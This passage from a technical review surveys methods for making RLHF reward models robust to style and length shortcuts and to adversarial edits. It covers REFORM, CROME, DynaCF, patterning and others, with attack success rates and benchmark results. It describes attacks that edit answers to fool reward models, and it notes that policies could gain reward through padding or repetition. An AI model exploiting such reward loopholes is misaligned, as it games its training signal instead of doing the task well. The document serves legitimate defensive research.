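The robustness tests alter the chosen answer in 512 test pairs per dataset and measure how much accuracy drops. Llama-3-70B made four kinds of changes: padding the text, capitalizing harmful words, repeating them, and misspelling them. Accuracy dropped less on average with REFORM than with ordinary training or RRM, although REFORM did slightly worse on capitalization. Pathmanathan and Huang give the average improvement as 35 to 45%, which is probably the relative reduction in the accuracy drop. The tests resemble REFORM's training data, because REFORM's search had also produced padded, misspelled and oddly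 capitalized answers.

Three published examples show what the improvement can look like. Each cell gives the scores of the chosen, rejected and altered chosen answers, in that order.

| Change to the chosen answer | Original reward model | After REFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 4.63 / 4.50 / −15.44 | 3.81 / 2.44 / 4.53 |
| Capitalized harmful words | 1.71 / 1.45 / −0.34 | 2.09 / 1.92 / 1.47 |
| Repeated harmful words | 3.28 / 2.08 / −8.38 | 3.39 / 2.84 / 8.75 |

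The original model ranks all three altered answers below the rejected one. After REFORM, the padded and repetitive answers correctly rank above it, but they also score higher than the clean originals. The repetitive version gains 5.4 points by repeating phrases about malware. Ranking these answers above the rejected one counts as correct when measuring accuracy, but a policy could gain reward by adding padding or repetition.

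Pathmanathan and Huang argue that this isn't a problem in practice, because RLHF keeps the policy close to its starting point and the starting policy rarely writes such text. This is plausible for short training runs, and they stopped theirs early. The analysis by Shang and colleagues suggests that in a longer run, rare answers with very high rewards can become common.

On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to 3 and 9 pairs, too few to distinguish from chance. Pathmanathan and Huang did not report results on RewardBench or RM-Bench. Gemini judged policies trained with the REFORM reward model, and answers selected with it in best-of-16, to be about as harmless as before or slightly more so.

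### What a failed search proves

After two rounds, Adv-RM's attack, which used one training recipe and one kind of second model, could no longer find errors that met its criterion. Other searches may still find some.

The measured benefit of adversarial training also depends on how much the attacker searches. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked a search-engine model before and after adversarial training. The training seemed to lower the attack's success rate a great deal when the search was small, but the reduction was much smaller when the search allowed 16 times as many candidate texts.

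They also tested whether training a reward model against one attack protects it from others, which Bukharin and colleagues had not tested with standard attacks. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model and attacked each with up to 512 edits per answer. The first three attacks in the table edit a rejected answer until it outscores the chosen one. One makes typos and word swaps, one replaces tokens using the reward model's gradients, and one uses a language model to suggest plausible replacement words. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the chosen answer and succeeds if the score rises. Lower success rates are better.

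| Training | Typos and word swaps | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible replacements | Inserted sentence | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% | 63.3% |
| Against typos and word swaps | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.8% | 63.0% |
| Against gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.0% | 63.2% |
| Against inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
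| Equal scores for paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.2% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Training against one attack usually helped most against that attack and less against the others. No method helped much against plausible replacements, although some of these may have improved the answer and so deserved a higher score. Paraphrase training, which resembles Wu and colleagues' method, offered almost no protection.

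Most attacks still succeeded after training with the combined method, but they became harder. Attacks with typos and word swaps needed 276 edits on average, up from 98, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 and a set of human preferences, shown in the last column, barely changed under any method.

Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies with the ordinary and the combined reward models. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the combined model's policy in 46.1% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, the split was 46.3% to 42.6%. A more strongly trained version of the combined model had a higher loss on ordinary held-out pairs than the reward model without adversarial training, but Gemini still preferred its policy, by 45.8% to 38.9% under the stronger penalty.

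## CROME: training on pairs edited to separate quality from style

CROME starts from the training answers, whereas Adv-RM and REFORM start from a reward model's mistakes. A language model edits the answers so that the two in a pair differ in one quality, and the edit determines the label. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared CROME with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier and simpler way of adding pairs, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*.

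### RRM: answers to the wrong prompt

Both answers in an ordinary pair address the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the winner from length or formatting without using the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this by adding four answers from two other prompts to each prompt and its two answers. It labels each on-topic answer as better than each off-topic one, which gives eight new pairs, and labels the six pairs of off-topic answers as ties. A style that was common among winners then also appears among losers, and the method requires no new text.

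Most of these pairs are too easy to be of much use in training. The team took a random half and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. Even so, the training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on the reasoning section fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. In best-of-64 selection, the average length of the chosen answers fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770.

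The ties contributed little. A policy trained without them scored slightly lower on a win rate corrected for length (51.7% against 52.5%) and slightly higher on MT-Bench (8.44 against 8.31).

Off-topic answers are obviously bad, though, so RRM's pairs teach a reward model to check relevance but not to prefer an accurate on-topic answer to a slightly inaccurate one.

### Edits along one quality

CROME generates the subtler pairs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, starting from about 60,000 pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset:

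1. Gemini reads a prompt with its two answers and names five qualities that matter for that prompt.
2. For each quality, it lists five things that raise or lower it.
3. It writes a worse version of the chosen answer for each quality, and a better version of the rejected answer. The original chosen answer beats its worse versions, and the better versions beat the original rejected answer.
4. It checks whether each edit changed the intended quality and nothing else.

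In one published example, the prompt is for a table with two possible causes of global warming. Both answers list greenhouse gas emissions and changes in land use. The chosen answer explains how each leads to warming, for instance that the gases trap heat. The rejected one omits these explanations and refers to a "Table 1" that it doesn't include. The model's list of the qualities that matter was accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

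To lower the accuracy of the chosen answer, it wrote that the gases "make the sky brighter" and that cleared land becomes smoother. To raise the accuracy of the rejected answer, it added that the gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more sunlight. Each edit gives a minimal pair, two answers meant to differ in only one respect.

CROME also adds pairs that differ in style and are labeled as ties. By default, it makes them without editing, by putting two existing answers under an unrelated prompt. If the prompt asks for a soup recipe, two answers about global warming are both useless, so their differences in length and tone shouldn't matter.

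An ordinary reward model then filters the new pairs. A minimal pair stays in if the model gives the right winner a probability below 80%, and a tie stays in if the model gives either answer a probability above 70%. This leaves about 150,000 of the roughly 660,000 new pairs. The final training set is 3.5 times the size of the original.

### The loss, and what a tie does to a length bonus

Let m be the reward margin on a pair with a winner, and Δ the difference between the two scores on a tie. The combined loss is

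loss = −Σ ln σ(m) − (λ/2) · Σ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

The first sum runs over the original pairs and the minimal pairs, and the second over the ties. λ is 1. (The paper prints the opposite sign before the tie term, which would reward large gaps, but its text describes the version above.)

If the reward model scores the original global-warming answer only 0.2 above the version with the bright sky, the loss on that pair is 0.598, and it falls as the gap widens. If the model scores the longer of the two original tables 2 points above the shorter one under the soup prompt, the loss on that tie is 1.127. The tie loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal.

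The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) points out that RRM avoided this problem by using a pairwise reward model, which takes both answers as input and outputs the probability that the first is better. CROME's tie term treats each tie as half a vote for each answer.

In the earlier 60:40 example, the best length bonus was 0.405. Adding 100 ties between answers of different lengths makes the count 110 to 90, and the best bonus falls to ln(110/90) = 0.201. More ties shrink the bonus further but never remove it.

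Even this assumes that the model applies the same bonus to every answer. CROME's ties all come from irrelevant answers, so a reward model could learn to ignore length in off-topic answers but still reward it in on-topic ones. Srivastava and colleagues describe the ties similarly, as teaching that bullet points deserve reward only if the content is relevant.

The CROME paper also tests ties that would close this gap. One version rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping its own style, and labels the two a tie under the original prompt. Another pairs an answer with its own paraphrase. Every version with ties beat a version trained on minimal pairs alone. Ties under unrelated prompts did best on RewardBench, and ties with matched content did best on reWordBench, which rewords RewardBench pairs while keeping their meaning. These results are consistent with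 irrelevant answers leaving some on-topic bias in place, but don't prove it.

### Why nobody has to list the surface features

Many earlier corrections target a named feature, usually length. CROME doesn't require naming such features in advance. Suppose true quality depends only on the prompt and a few attributes of the answer, such as accuracy. If an edit changes only accuracy, both answers have the same length, tone and Markdown. The contributions of these and any other unchanged features cancel in the reward margin, so a bonus for length can't reduce the loss on that pair.

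Srivastava and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified case in which every attribute is either present or absent and quality is a simple formula in those attributes. The error in what the reward model learns about quality is at most

c · R · (4/k + √(8 · log(k + ℓ) / m))

Here k is the number of quality attributes, ℓ is the number of surface features, and m is the number of edited pairs. R measures how much of the true formula lies outside its largest terms, and c is a constant. Because ℓ appears only inside a logarithm, raising it from 10 to 1,000 with five quality attributes increases the square-root term by only about 60%.

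The proof assumes a perfect editor that identifies the right qualities, changes one at a time, and never changes a surface feature. It also assumes that training uses the exact difference in quality instead of just the winner, and it covers only the minimal pairs, not the ties.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, edits to an answer's quality also change some of its surface features, so they add pairs labeled as ties. The ties can't fully correct for this, because a reward model can fit them and still give relevant answers a bonus for those features.

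### What the edits leave behind

Language models often make changes they weren't asked to make when they edit text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rewrite movie reviews so that they did or didn't begin with a vowel, and to change nothing else. One review full of typos had a reward of −7.6, which rose to −5.6 after a rewrite that also corrected the typos. When GPT-4o rewrote it again so that it began with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the whole gain came from correcting the typos.

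To fix this, they compare the first rewrite with the second, because both have passed through the editor. CROME compares an edited answer with an unedited one, so its reward model could learn to recognize Gemini's writing. Editing in both directions should limit this, because Gemini's text is preferred when it improves a rejected answer but not when it degrades a chosen one. However, the filter removes easy pairs, which may upset this balance if one direction is easier than the other.

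Length is harder to separate from quality. Edits for completeness usually add text when they improve an answer and remove text when they degrade it, so the preferred answer is usually the longer one in both cases. In the global-warming example, the better versions for accuracy and completeness are both longer than the original, and the worse version for clarity is shorter. Only the edits for conciseness favor the shorter answer.

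The same example also contains a less visible error. To make the chosen answer less concise, Gemini added an explanation that trees absorb sunlight and that, once they are gone, "that sunlight is reflected back, causing warming". This contradicts the previous sentence, which describes cleared land as reflecting less sunlight, so the edit made the answer less accurate as well as less concise. (The original sentence is doubtful too, since cleared land usually reflects more sunlight than forest.) The edit still passed the automatic check, which rejected one of the ten edits to this example. The label is still right, but the pair doesn't isolate concision, so the reward model could learn from either fault.

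The line between quality and style also depends on the prompt. Format counts as a quality here because the user asked for a table. That is sensible, but it means that Gemini determines for each prompt which features should affect the reward model's scores.

The procedure also requires many model calls. If each instruction is a separate call, one original pair takes 26 calls: one to name the qualities, five to list what affects them, ten to edit and ten to check. That comes to about 1.6 million calls for 60,000 pairs, while RRM requires none.

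### Accuracy on RewardBench and reWordBench

Srivastava and colleagues trained pairwise and scalar reward models from each of three base models. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for ordinary training, RRM and CROME, in that order. All three methods used UltraFeedback, so the RRM figures differ from those in the original RRM paper.

| Base model | Type | Average of four sections | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
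| Gemma 2 9B | pairwise | 81.2 / 82.5 / 87.8 | 63.6 / 71.1 / 72.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | scalar | 79.1 / 83.5 / 85.5 | 58.9 / 69.2 / 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | pairwise | 78.2 / 82.0 / 83.2 | 52.9 / 64.8 / 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | scalar | 72.7 / 78.2 / 80.8 | 46.3 / 59.7 / 58.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | pairwise | 53.8 / 66.2 / 70.7 | 33.3 / 43.8 / 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | scalar | 65.5 / 67.0 / 72.5 | 38.3 / 49.3 / 53.6 |

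CROME's headline gains over RRM are up to 5.4 points on average, 13.18 on safety and 7.19 on reasoning. These figures probably come from a single run of the pairwise Gemma 2 9B model, because that model's mean gains over three runs are lower, at 5.30, 12.44 and 7.12.

Few of these gains are on Chat Hard. CROME beats ordinary training there by 7 to 17 points, and RRM beats it by 7 to 13. CROME scores higher than RRM in three of the six cases and lower in the other three. This may be because many Chat Hard pairs test whether an answer fits the request. RRM trains directly on that, while CROME's training data has no pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one.

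On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, CROME was slightly less accurate (74.0%) than ordinary training (74.6%) and RRM (75.2%), all pairwise. A small loss would make sense if the other models gained some of their accuracy from surface features that also occur in the held-out pairs.

The data for reWordBench weren't public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the test from its description. The pairwise Gemma 2 9B models scored 60.0% with ordinary training, 64.7% with RRM and 72.7% with CROME, which led on 21 of 23 rewrites. CROME's lead over RRM is 8.0 points on the rewritten pairs and 5.3 on the originals, so about two thirds of the lead existed before any rewriting, and the rest is extra robustness.

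CROME's results depend on the quality of the model that edits the pairs. With the open model Gemma 3 27B in place of Gemini, CROME still beat RRM on reWordBench, but only by 3.2 points. It averaged 85.2% on RewardBench and scored lower than RRM on Chat Hard, 68.8% to 72.0%.

### Best-of-N selection

Gemma 2 9B wrote N answers to each of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4 compared the picks. At N = 4, CROME's pick won 28.0% of comparisons with RRM's and lost 14.1%. At N = 32, it won 45.5% and lost 22.0%. CROME won about twice as often as it lost in both cases, but ties were less common at N = 32, probably because two reward models often pick the same answer when there are only four.

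On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, the responses CROME picked complied with harmful requests less often than those picked by the other two reward models. At N = 32 the rate was 39.4% for CROME, 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for ordinary training, while refusals of harmless prompts stayed near 6% for all three. Compliance with harmful requests rose with N for all three, though more slowly for CROME, whose rate was 32.2% at N = 2. All three must therefore score some harmful answers above refusals.

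Srivastava and colleagues didn't use CROME to train a policy with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues' PPO results show that a reward model that picks good responses in best-of-N sampling won't necessarily produce a good policy.

### CausalRM: separating the features inside the model

CausalRM, from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, pursues the same aim without new data. It splits the internal state that a scalar reward model reads into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512, and only the causal part feeds the score. Its loss is

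loss = L_pref + 0.001 · (K_c + K_n) + 0.001 · L_rec − 0.05 · L_adv

L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss. K_c and K_n penalize the information in each part. L_rec is the error in rebuilding the original state from both parts, which stops the model from discarding information. L_adv is the loss of a small adversary that predicts the winner from the non-causal part. The adversary learns to lower L_adv while the rest of the model learns to raise it, so the non-causal part should end up useless for predicting the winner.

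However, a surface feature can also predict the label. If longer answers win 60% of the time, the adversary can use length, so training removes length from the non-causal part, while L_pref encourages the causal part to encode it. Only the K_c penalty discourages this, and it is weak. By a rough estimate, encoding whether an answer is long adds about 0.001 per pair to the loss, while the best length bonus lowers the loss by 0.020 when nothing else separates the answers.

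Yang and colleagues prove that the right split can be recovered. Their proof assumes several environments in which the surface features vary and their link to quality changes, while the causal part has the same distribution in all of them. The training loss, however, has no term that compares environments.

The test results are nevertheless good. For length, Yang and colleagues sorted correct solutions to math problems into bins by length and averaged the normalized reward in each bin. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03, compared with 0.14 when they replaced the two parts with a single compressed one, 0.13 without the adversary, and 0.12 for ODIN, which learns separate scores for length and quality. The bins contain solutions to different problems, so this doesn't test the effect of adding words while holding the content fixed.

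A second test rules out the possibility that the figure is low only because the scores barely vary. When Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer of a solution from right to wrong, CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model. CROME trains on minimal pairs of this kind, and this edit is so simple that the editor is unlikely to get it wrong.

For what they call sycophantic bias, they added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the Anthropic training data. They also started from a language model that already favored the phrase. At test time, 30% of answers had the phrase, regardless of quality. The last two columns give pairwise accuracy, with the change from training on clean data in brackets.

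| Reward model | Anthropic test pairs | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% (−11.4) | 53.9% (−5.8) |
| InfoRM (one compressed part) | 66.8% (−4.0) | 57.3% (−2.5) |
| CausalRM | 70.6% (−1.7) | 61.2% (−1.1) |

The phrase is closer to a stock opening than to sycophancy, but it is a strong cue for which answer was chosen. It appears only in the chosen answer in 64% of training pairs and only in the rejected answer in 4%. When just one answer has it, that answer is therefore the chosen one 94% of the time, which would justify a reward bonus of ln 16 = 2.77. The loss doesn't make clear why CausalRM resists such a cue, since nothing marks the phrase as irrelevant. Removing either the adversary or the split lowered the score on this test by more than 3 points, so both matter, but the reason remains unclear.

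Yang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO. On two math benchmarks, the policy trained with CausalRM averaged 74.0%, against 67.8% with an ordinary reward model and 72.5% with GoalRM, the best of the other methods. Training CausalRM took 6.5 hours, only slightly longer than the 6.2 hours for an ordinary reward model on the same hardware.

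## DynaCF and patterning: giving the same training pairs different weights

CROME and RRM add pairs to the training set, while DynaCF and patterning keep the same pairs and change how much each one counts in the loss. Reweighting fixed the earlier 60:40 example only because the developer already knew that length was the problem. DynaCF and patterning use the reward model to estimate which pairs encourage a shortcut. DynaCF does this during training, while patterning does it after a complete first training run and then trains again.

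### DynaCF: edits that shouldn't matter

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a chosen answer's length or formatting does no harm if the reward model would prefer the answer without it. For each training pair, they neutralize surface features in the chosen answer, keep the prompt and the rejected answer unchanged, and measure how much the reward margin changes.

Fixed rules make the edits, without a language model. In chat and safety answers, the rules remove Markdown, repeated sentences and flattering or overconfident phrases. They also shorten the chosen answer if it is much longer than the rejected one. In math, they remove only greetings, headings and similar padding. In code, they trim the explanation around the program and leave its logic unchanged. An edited answer must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original in chat and safety, 75% in code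 and 85% in math. Edits to math and code must also keep every number.

Let m be the pair's reward margin and m_k its margin after edit k. The sensitivity score s and the pair's weight w are

s = average of |m − m_k| + μ · (share of edits with m_k < 0)

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Training multiplies the pair's Bradley-Terry loss by w. A negative m_k means the edit flipped the verdict, and μ sets the penalty for a flip. The paper doesn't give the value of μ, so the following invented example assumes 0.5, with a rejected answer that scores 1.0.

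| Version of the chosen answer | Score | Margin | Change in margin | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Without Markdown | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | no |
| Shortened | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 | yes |

The average change is 0.4 and half the edits flip the verdict, so s = 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.65 and w = 0.35. The pair's loss falls from 0.474 to 0.166. The pair still trains the model to prefer the chosen answer, but with about a third of its original weight.

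The score depends on the size of the change, so a pair can get the minimum weight even if the edit doesn't come close to reversing the model's preference. If an edit lowers the margin from 4 to 3, s is 1 and w is 0.1. This matters little, because the unweighted loss at a margin of 4 is only 0.018.

The 60:40 example shows how the method acts on a length bias. Suppose the model has learned a bonus d for the longer answer. In the 60 pairs where the longer answer is the chosen one, shortening it to the length of the other removes the bonus, so the margin changes by d and the weight becomes 1 − d. In the other 40 pairs the chosen answer is already the shorter one, so the rules don't shorten it and the weight stays at 1. The best bonus then satisfies

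d = ln(60 · (1 − d) / 40)

which gives d = 0.19, less than half of the original 0.405. The bonus doesn't disappear, because the weights return to 1 as it shrinks.

### What DynaCF changed

Liu and colleagues trained two reward models on the human-labelled HelpSteer3 pairs, one from Qwen3-4B and one from Qwen3-8B. The table shows their accuracy in percent with ordinary training and with DynaCF.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
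|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.3 → 91.1 | 74.4 → 78.2 | 41.3 → 50.0 | 69.0 → 73.1 | 63.5 → 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3 → 90.4 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 49.8 → 54.4 | 72.2 → 74.2 | 67.9 → 68.0 |

Hard accuracy rose by 8.7 and 4.6 points, Normal accuracy also rose, and Easy accuracy barely changed. If DynaCF had only reduced style bias, Easy accuracy would have fallen. By the formulas in the RM-Bench illustration, the smaller model's style bonus fell from 0.79 to 0.67, while its mean quality margin rose from 0.57 to 0.67. So DynaCF seems to have improved the model's judgment about as much as it reduced its bias.

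The paper reports no repeated runs. Wang and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model five times on the same data, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.8 points on Normal and 1.2 on Hard. If the Qwen models vary as much, the larger model's 1.4-point gain in Normal accuracy could be due to chance, but the gains on Hard probably aren't.

The smaller model improved most on safety, from 80.5% to 88.7%, and least on code, from 62.6% to 63.4%.

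The timing of the weights turned out to be crucial. Liu and colleagues varied how often they recomputed the scores for Qwen3-4B:

| Scores computed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Once, before training | 88.7 | 72.1 | 38.5 |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 90.0 | 73.2 | 40.2 |
| At intervals of 20% of training | 90.6 | 75.2 | 44.1 |
| At intervals of 5% of training | 91.0 | 77.2 | 48.4 |
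| Throughout training | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |

Weights fixed before training hurt performance on all three groups. The model has not yet learned any preferences at that point, so its margins can't be used to predict which shortcuts it will adopt, and the weights suppress useful pairs more or less at random. Even scores computed after the warm-up (the first 5% of training) became outdated. This is expected from the 60:40 calculation, because the right weight for a pair depends on the current size of the bonus.

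DynaCF also tested training on the edited pairs directly, as an extra loss. This lowered the RM-Bench average from 73.1% to 72.6% or 71.8%, depending on the strength of the loss, which was still above the 69.0% from ordinary training. CROME gained from training on edited pairs, but its edits change the quality of an answer and so add information about what makes an answer good, whereas DynaCF's edits are supposed to leave quality unchanged.

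DynaCF's edits can remove useful text, because a chat answer has to keep only 55% overlap with the original. The margin should then fall, and DynaCF would reduce the weight of the pair even though the model was right to value the content. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that the method examines only the chosen answer, so it can miss shortcuts in the rejected one. The extra scoring added 12 to 13% overhead to training.

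### Patterning: computing the weights that give a wanted result

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, proposed choosing the behavior a model should learn and then calculating what training data would produce it. They tested the idea on a language model with 3 million parameters and on a bracket-matching task that a small model can solve in two different ways. Reweighting the training examples changed how often the models learned each solution. Wang and colleagues then applied the method to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, with 74,508 pairs from the Skywork collection:

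1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way.
2. Collect 400 slightly different versions of it. To get them, a sampler continues training in small steps with random noise added, and a pull toward the trained model keeps the versions close to it.
3. For each version, record the loss on every training pair and the average loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons in RM-Bench.
4. From these records, estimate how giving a training pair more weight would move each of the three RM-Bench losses. This is the pair's susceptibility.
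5. Choose the wanted shift in the three losses and solve for the pair weights that would produce it.
6. Train a new reward model with those weights.

The sampling replaces an impossible experiment. To measure each pair's effect directly, one would have to retrain the model 74,508 times.

The susceptibility of pair j for an RM-Bench loss φ is

χ_j(φ) = −Cov[φ, ℓ_j − L]

Here ℓ_j is the loss on pair j, L is the average loss over all training pairs, and the covariance runs over the sampled versions. An invented example with three versions shows how to read it:

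| Version | ℓ_j − L | Easy loss | Hard loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Versions that fit this pair better do better on Hard and worse on Easy. The pair's susceptibility is −0.013 for the Hard loss and +0.007 for the Easy loss, so giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss. The Skywork collection includes real pairs of this kind from OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter style bias. In chat, these pairs have average susceptibilities of −0.074 for Hard and +0.026 for Easy.

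The weight of pair j is then

ρ_j = 1 + α · χ_jᵀ (χχᵀ)⁻¹ dμ

χ_j lists the pair's three susceptibilities, and χ is the table of all of them. The target dμ = (2, −1, −2) gives the wanted shifts in the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, and α = 250 sets the strength. The term (χχᵀ)⁻¹ corrects for the tendency of the three losses to move together. Of all the weightings that would produce the shift, this one changes the weights least, as measured by the sum of squared changes.

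The target is deliberately set to raise the Easy loss, because a model that stops rewarding style also loses the Easy accuracy it gained from doing so.

The weights average 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.56, and about 5.3% (some 3,900) are negative. With a negative weight, a pair's loss would fall without limit as the model got the pair more wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore swap the chosen and rejected answers in these pairs and use the absolute value of the weight.

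The swap is a rough substitute for the negative weight because it pushes the current reward margin, m, down e^m times as hard. For a pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of 2, that is about seven times as hard.

The formula also holds only for small changes, but the shifts it prescribes are about as big as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore used the theory to set the direction of the change and chose the target and its strength by trying several combinations.

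### Patterning results and the price of a high Hard score

The next table shows accuracy after ordinary training and the change in points under four sets of weights, all averaged over five runs.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Main target | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
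| Milder target | −6.8 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Main target, 2,112 pairs reset to weight 1 | −10.9 | +0.1 | +14.6 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Separate targets for each domain | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |

By the illustration's formulas, patterning with the main target cut the style bonus from 0.67 to 0.23, but the mean quality margin also fell from 0.48 to 0.40. Patterning reduced the bias far more than DynaCF did, without improving judgment. The two results come from different base models and training data, so they don't show which method is better.

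The milder target, which uses (4, −1, −2) and a strength of 100, is arguably a better tradeoff. It achieves about two thirds of the gain on Hard with half the loss on Easy and almost no loss on RewardBench 2.

The domains responded very differently to the main target:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Math | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
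| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

In chat, Hard accuracy rose by 36.0 points and ended level with Easy accuracy, so on average the model no longer favors the richer style. But both are still more than 8 points below Normal accuracy, and all three should be about equal if style no longer mattered. A difference in style probably still raises scores for some prompts and lowers them for others.

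In code, Hard accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Even the separate targets, which put the most emphasis on code, raised it by 2.1 points, with a standard error of 2.2. These results are consistent with Wang and Murfet's theory, in which reweighting can't produce a change that the training pairs don't influence. Skywork may contain too few pairs in which the better program looks worse.

Patterning does more than correct for length. It tends to give lower weights to pairs whose chosen answer is longer, but the correlation is only −0.23. The formatting features correlate with the weights even less, and hardly at all among pairs of similar length, so the reweighting acts more on length than on Markdown.

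Wang and colleagues also tried weights based on length alone. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose by 30.0 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 41.3 and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4. This length correction was harsh, because its formula gives a pair a negative weight once the length advantage of the chosen answer is about 0.4 standard deviations above the average. They concede that a gentler version might do better.

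### The pairs that taught the model to answer

The largest loss was on RM-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming, where Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points to 52.2%. The model ranks a brief refusal above a full, helpful answer in nearly half of these comparisons. Normal accuracy fell by 16.8 points, so training weakened the model's judgment as well as its bias. The correct answers to these prompts are long because they are helpful, so a preference for shorter answers lowers accuracy.

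To find the cause, Wang and colleagues looked for similar training pairs, in which a refusal loses to a real answer. They found 3,466, with an average weight of 0.51. In one, the user asks how the characters in a story might quietly put out a campfire, and the rejected answer refuses. The effect was strongest in the 2,112 pairs whose chosen answer was more than twice as long as the refusal. Those pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27.3% had their labels swapped, so the new weights trained the model to prefer the refusal in nearly 600 of them.

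Almost 93% of the 2,112 pairs come from WildGuard, a safety dataset within Skywork, and nearly all of those have harmless prompts. Length accounts for about 60% of the drop in the pairs' weights, since other pairs with equally lopsided lengths had an average weight of 0.56. Something specific to refusals accounts for the rest. A likely reason is that the main target raises the Easy loss without specifying where. Pairs that train the model to answer harmless questions lower that loss, so the formula gives them low weights.

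Wang and colleagues then tested the explanation by resetting the 2,112 weights to 1, keeping the others, and training again. On harmless prompts, the drop in Easy accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the drop in Normal accuracy from 16.8 to 4.5. The overall gain in Hard accuracy rose slightly, to 14.6 points, and overall Normal accuracy returned to the level of ordinary training. So the weights on less than 3% of the training pairs caused about two thirds of the damage and contributed nothing to the reduction in bias.

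This traceability is an advantage of weighting over methods that edit a reward model's internals, because a person can read the pair behind each weight. Somebody still had to notice the failure first, and they did because RM-Bench happens to include harmless prompts.

### Fifteen targets, and other models

The more systematic remedy sets a target for each domain separately. RM-Bench has five domains if the harmful and harmless safety prompts count as two, and each domain has an Easy, a Normal and a Hard loss, so the target covers fifteen losses. In every domain, it raises the Easy loss, lowers the Hard loss by the same amount and keeps the Normal loss fixed.

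This largely prevented the collapse on harmless prompts, where Easy accuracy fell by 1.7 points, Normal rose by 1.0 and Hard rose by 9.8. In chat, accuracy rose by 4.5 points on Normal and 12.1 on Hard, which suggests better judgment. The result in math was closer to a trade-off, as accuracy rose by 22.7 points on Hard but fell by 17.2 on Easy and 1.8 on Normal.

The finer target distorts the training data more. It swaps the labels of 18.1% of the pairs, or about 13,500, and reduces the weight of Magpie Ultra, which supplies 30% of the pairs. In Magpie Ultra, an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen answers and a base model wrote the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues estimate that these pairs are mostly good for the reward model but help more on Easy than on Hard, so the formula gives them less weight. This may partly explain why RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points, although the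 paper doesn't test this.

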